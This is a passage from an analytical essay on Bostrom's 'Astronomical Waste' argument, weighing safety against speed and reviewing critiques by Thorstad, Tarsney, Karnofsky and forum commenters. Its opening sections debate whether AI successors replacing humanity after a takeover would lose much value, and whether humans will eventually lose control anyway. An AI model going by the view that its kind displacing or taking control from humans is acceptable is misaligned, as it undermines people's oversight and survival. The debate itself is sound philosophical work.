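Charlie Guthmann, replying to Barnett, doubted this because new drugs take many years to test and approve. A fixed lag does not weaken the argument much, since delaying AI by a decade would still delay the drugs by a decade. The objection is stronger if laboratories, trials and politics limit how fast medicine advances, because earlier AI would then bring treatments forward by less.

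Barnett also thinks that delay would barely reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the faults they found, and he expects the same of AI. That supports using AI to learn about it, but it does not obviously support going faster, and learning from accidents does not help if the first serious one kills everyone. A commenter called titotal also observed that people find it harder to adapt when change is very quick.

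The claim about replacement relies on too narrow a reading of *Astronomical Waste*. The paper's definition of existential risk covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction, so an AI civilization that filled the supercluster with machinery but contained no good lives would count as an existential catastrophe. But Barnett is right that a total utilitarian has no special reason to prefer human lives, so the dispute depends on what the AI successors would be like. If they had equally good lives, and as many of them, replacing humanity would lose almost nothing by Bostrom's count.

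AI systems might have no experiences at all, which Bostrom has described as "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this fear wrongly assumes that only biological brains can produce moral value. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's larger estimate must partly agree with Barnett, because all the minds in that estimate run on computers. However, those minds are simulations of human brains, and an AI system might be built very differently. Dylan Richardson replied that AI minds might have only brief flashes of experience, or suffer terribly, or form a single vast mind, and might never build a civilization. Someone can therefore believe that computers can be conscious and still doubt that these AI systems would live well.

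Some dangers from AI would leave no successor to humanity. Toby Tremlett pointed out to Barnett that people might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could maintain themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the computers would stop. Bostrom's original argument applies unchanged to that case.

David Denkenberger raised a different objection, arguing that the far future can be ignored only if an AI civilization would be worth the same as a human one to within one part in a billion. Barnett answered that humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover now gains only a little time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replied that even a tiny chance of keeping control would still matter enormously. He is right about the arithmetic, since a one-in-a-billion chance of securing 10²³ lives is worth 10¹⁴ lives, more than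 ten thousand times the present population.

That reply assumes that human control would lead to a better future. Vasco Grilo asked whether dinosaurs or other primates would have welcomed the rise of humans. If nobody can tell which civilization would be better, the expected difference in value could be close to zero even if the actual difference is large. But at this scale, a preference for humans can matter even if it is uncertain, and Barnett gives no positive reason to expect AI successors to do as well.

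### What aliens would use

Alien civilizations might also use resources that humanity left behind. In the 2025 forum post *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, the best guess is that they would take 84% of what a spacefaring humanity would have used, and the conservative figure is 64%. The post draws on earlier models of how often such civilizations arise and how fast they spread.

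These percentages depend on an unusual way of making decisions. A vast enough universe may contain exact copies of us, who make the same choices because they are in the same situation. There would be more copies where civilizations are common, but not so common that the copies would see aliens, since we see none. Someone who treats their choice as settling what all the copies do will therefore give those regions more weight. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what a person's own act causes, the hypothesis is mostly false, according to the post.

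A billion years of settlement could support 10³⁰ biological lives, so even an 84% recovery would leave 1.6 × 10²⁹ of them lost. The recovered share also counts only if aliens would create about as much value as humans, a question the post leaves for later work. According to the post, another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth within the one to two billion years that the planet stays habitable, though resources would decay in the meantime.

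The argument gives little support for developing AI faster. If a nuclear war or pandemic wiped out humanity, aliens could still use the resources in space, but an AI that replaced humanity might spread through space and take them first. The post therefore suggests that preventing extinction from nuclear or biological weapons might matter less relative to making the civilization that leaves Earth a good one.

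Humanity would have a reason to hurry if aliens would waste the resources they took. Bostrom counted potential lives in only one supercluster in *Astronomical Waste* because of such rivals, but humanity would lose very little to them through a short delay. Suppose that humans and aliens both expand at nearly the speed of light and would meet a billion light years from Earth. If humans started a year later, the two would meet about half a light year closer to Earth, and humanity would lose about 1.5 billionths of its volume. A delay of nearly seven million years would still be worthwhile if it raised humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point.

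## Doubts about letting possible lives set priorities

Bostrom's 2003 paper mainly compared safety with speed, and the number of future lives cancels out of that comparison. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he used such numbers to compare safety with anything else an altruist might do. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people will live even without space colonization. Cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

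Bostrom estimated that space settlement and simulated minds could allow 10⁵² or more future lives. Even after giving this figure only a 1% chance of being right, he valued reducing risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point at 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, as readers worked out in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*. The ten-billion-fold error doesn't change his conclusion, because no present-day charity could match either number.

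Other philosophers have made similar comparisons. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents for each life saved, nearly all of them future lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life from malaria with bed nets costs about $5,000.

### Possible lives and expected lives

Bostrom's 10⁵² is the number of people who could live if everything went well, not the expected number. In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), Toby Newberry estimated the expected number at about 10³⁰.

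Newberry estimates the number of future lives for several sizes of civilization by multiplying how long humanity might last by how many people it could support. Eleven billion people per century on Earth for a million years makes about 10¹⁴ lives. The total is about 10²⁷ for a civilization that fills the Solar System and about 10³⁵ for one that fills the Milky Way. Readers then judge how likely each scenario is.

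Newberry's totals are less reliable than his method. He describes a sceptic who gives humanity a one-in-10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, rules out any wider expansion and expects almost no digital people. He puts that sceptic's total at 10²⁸ lives, but the inputs give about 10²³. His main estimate also looks too low by his own figures. He allows 10⁴⁵ lives or more for a civilization spanning billions of galaxies, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a civilization would add 10³⁶ lives.

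A bigger problem is how long these civilizations last. For the Solar System, Newberry takes the midpoint of a range from one million to five billion years, and considers only natural dangers there, such as nearby supernovae. He argues that human-made dangers could subtract at most a million years, whereas lasting safety could add hundreds of millions. This argument is good only if lasting safety is reasonably likely.

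### Thorstad's three objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. He first distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe within a single period such as a century, from cumulative risk, the chance over the whole future. If the risk in each century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

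Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ applies to cumulative risk, which makes it harder to achieve than its size suggests. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the risk in every century below about two in a million. Ord puts the risk this century at one in six, roughly 90,000 times higher. People today can perhaps make their own century safer, but they have little control over dangers in the year 500,000. This objection no longer holds if the risk falls steeply by itself after the next century or two.

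Thorstad also objects that researchers often treat one danger as if it were the only one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated in 2017 that a $250 billion biosecurity programme could save a year of life for as little as 12.5 cents if it removed 1% of the risk of biological catastrophe. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for the next million years. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50, because people who escaped the pandemic would probably die out from something else within a few centuries. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is $250. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

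Those are the lowest costs in the range, and the highest are in the millions of dollars. But if the total risk is 1% per century, the programme could still beat the health charities even if its effects ended with this century.

Thorstad also objects that the number of people a place can support is a poor predictor of how many will live there. Women averaged more than five children each in 1965 and now average about 2.3, and the rate is still falling. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if it settled at 1.66, each generation would be about a fifth smaller than the last, so there would be only 20 to 30 billion future births. Bostrom's cut of 10⁻⁸ in existential risk would then save 200 to 300 lives instead of a hundred million.

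Groups that have large families might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling quickly in those groups too, and that children often don't share their parents' views on family size. But assuming a constant birth rate for thousands of years is also very speculative. The objection is even weaker against Bostrom's larger estimates, because simulated minds need not reproduce as humans do. Thorstad accepts that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to filling the available space.

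### What constant risk does to the argument

Thorstad sets out a more general model in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

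At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later centuries as they were. Their chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If they survive, they get the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. So the gain is:

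f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because the level of risk cancels out. Even removing all of it is worth only one century.

Cutting the risk r by d percentage points gains d × v/r, which is smaller when the risk is higher. Someone who is pessimistic about every century therefore has less reason to wait for extra safety, because the people they save will probably not last long, whereas in Bostrom's trade-off, pessimism about reaching the stars gave more reason to wait.

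The gains are larger if later centuries are worth more than this one. Settlers spreading in all directions would reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of time, and value might grow at the same rate. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century, instead of a tenth of its value, and cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth would be worth 75 million times its value.

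Thorstad does not apply his model to the choice between safety and speed, but it can be applied. If colonization could begin now, each century afterwards had the same value, and the risk stayed at one in six per century, then cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 centuries, or six years of value. Each year of delay would lose a year that people had a five-in-six chance of living to enjoy. The break-even delay is therefore 6 ÷ 5/6, or about seven years, compared with Bostrom's 10 million.

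The next table keeps this century's risk at one in six and changes only the risk in later centuries.

| Risk per century after this one | Break-even delay for one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 7 years |
| 1 in 100 | 120 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,000 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2 million years |
| 1 in 10 million | 12 million years |

The last row is close to Bostrom's own assumption, because a civilization with that level of risk would last a billion years on average.

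### Whether the danger ends

Bostrom's answer therefore depends on the risk becoming very low after colonization. Many people who worry about extinction believe in a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. They think humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries.

Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the argument, provided the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then add 16 centuries to humanity's expected future. If the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, the same reduction would add only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to the safe period.

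Thorstad doubts that settling space would make people safe soon enough. A second planet would protect well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the combined risk from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. Most of Ord's total risk estimate of one in six comes from human-made dangers such as engineered diseases and AI, which could reach Mars too. Thorstad allows that colonies many light years apart might be safe from each other's disasters, but he expects such colonies to take many millennia.

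Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason for optimism. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this can eventually push the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner attributes the danger to consumption, when most of it comes from new technology, and that countries tend to spend too little on safety that benefits everyone.

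The essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, posted on a forum in December 2025, argues that even a modest chance of lasting safety is enough to make preventing extinction very valuable. It supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that people who avert one catastrophe will reach it before another kills them. Together these make preventing extinction a hundred times less valuable than if lasting safety were certain, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10³⁰ lives or more.

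This reply works well for the choice between safety and speed. If survivors of this century have a 10% chance of reducing the risk to one in 10 million, the break-even delay is about 1.2 million years. It is 120,000 years with a 1% chance and still 12,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance. To bring the delay back down to a few years, Thorstad would have to be almost certain that humanity will never be safe.

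A long dangerous period also reduces the value of speed and safety by the same proportion. If humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving later dangers and reaching the stars, making this century safer and reaching the stars sooner are each worth a hundredth as much as they would be if success were certain. Both therefore lose value relative to bed nets, which save people now whatever happens later.

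One commenter pointed out that the essay's defence changes the original argument. The essay suggests that very advanced AI might end the danger, so supporters now have to believe in a technology that can remove every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in *High risk, low reward* because it raises too many separate questions, although it may be the possibility that matters most for his conclusion.

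### Whether today's efforts have lasting effects

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether people can predictably change the far future. He compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, while work on preventing extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

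That second figure is deliberately low. Tarsney supposes that everyone on Earth could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point if they worked on nothing else for a thousand years. He then works out what share of that labour a million dollars would buy.

The benefit lasts until a later event cancels it. Humanity might survive this time and die out in another catastrophe. Or, if humanity had died out, aliens or another species on Earth might have replaced it, so that its survival would have made less difference from then on. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, which makes the chance that the benefit is still there after t years e^(−rt). The expected value of the million dollars is:

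2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

The scenario runs from a thousand years in the future until the last stars burn out. Settlers set off at the start and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and an average star supports 300 million people.

Preventing extinction does more good than the health programmes if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or 1.3% per century. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, the threshold falls to 0.000000012. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.0018 a year, which is above both thresholds. Thorstad also thinks Tarsney assumes settlers would spread too fast, since people on a new planet would have little reason to leave until it filled up. If they advance five light years every thousand years, the first threshold falls to 0.0000145.

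But Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to pick one value of r when nobody knows what it is. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of large-scale space settlement and, given that, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million, these chances alone make preventing extinction about 47 times as good as the health programmes. Adding small chances of faster ships and of stars surrounded by simulated minds raises the advantage to more than 10¹¹ times. Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future still holds, although it may depend on very unlikely outcomes.

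### A reason to give the argument only some weight

In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, accepted that most of the good people do may come from their effects on later generations. He saw no obvious flaw in the argument of *Astronomical Waste*, but gave it only limited weight because it relies on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future.

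Karnofsky also thought people have usually helped the future most by taking solid opportunities in their own time. The inventors of the steam engine were not trying to improve the lives of people centuries later. He knew of few successes by people who had acted on uncertain arguments about the far future.

This record is less informative about extinction, because a disaster that somebody prevented leaves little trace, and few people before the twentieth century had any way to reduce the risk. Karnofsky considered catastrophic risk a promising area for donors but objected to calling it clearly the most important cause. Bostrom's count cannot settle that question without good evidence that particular projects work.

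### Ethical doubts

On a person-affecting view, 10⁵² lives that never begin are no loss. The best reply is that extinction could be terrible for other reasons. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that killed 99% of people with one that killed everybody, and thought the second would be many times worse. Extinction would end all art and science, for example, and leave earlier generations' projects unfinished.

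*A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* also argues that the importance of the long-term future need not depend on how many people live in it. Forethought points out that many moral views besides total utilitarianism treat the long-term future as very important. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they do not include a number like 10³⁰, so they cannot show that reducing extinction risk by one in a billion is better than providing a bed net.

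Others doubt that value adds up without limit. Each extra life may add less as the total grows, so that the value of the future approaches a ceiling. Safety would then matter even more relative to speed, because a civilization that started millions of years late could still get close to the ceiling if it survived. But present-day aid would matter much more relative to both. Tarsney notes the possible reply that even a small chance that total utilitarianism is correct could outweigh every other view, since so much is at stake if it is. Philosophers disagree about whether to handle moral uncertainty this way, and anyone who distrusts arguments based on tiny chances of enormous gains will distrust this one too.

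That distrust is the most serious of the ethical doubts. Tarsney says the advantage of preventing extinction could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value infinite. A commenter replied that every other action also has some chance of creating them, so all actions would have infinite expected value and nobody could rank them.

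Tarsney's own reply replaces expected value with a weaker rule, under which one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. A long shot usually doesn't beat a sure thing under this rule. But people are very unsure how much value the universe already contains, and if that uncertainty is wide enough, the long shot can win. In Tarsney's example, the uncertainty would have to span about 5 × 10¹³ times the benefit of the health programmes. He considers this borderline, so a utilitarian might be free to choose either option.

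The doubt is much weaker when the probabilities are larger. It applies to a donor whose million dollars improves humanity's chances by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, but hardly to governments deciding whether to accept a few years' delay to improve those chances by one percentage point.
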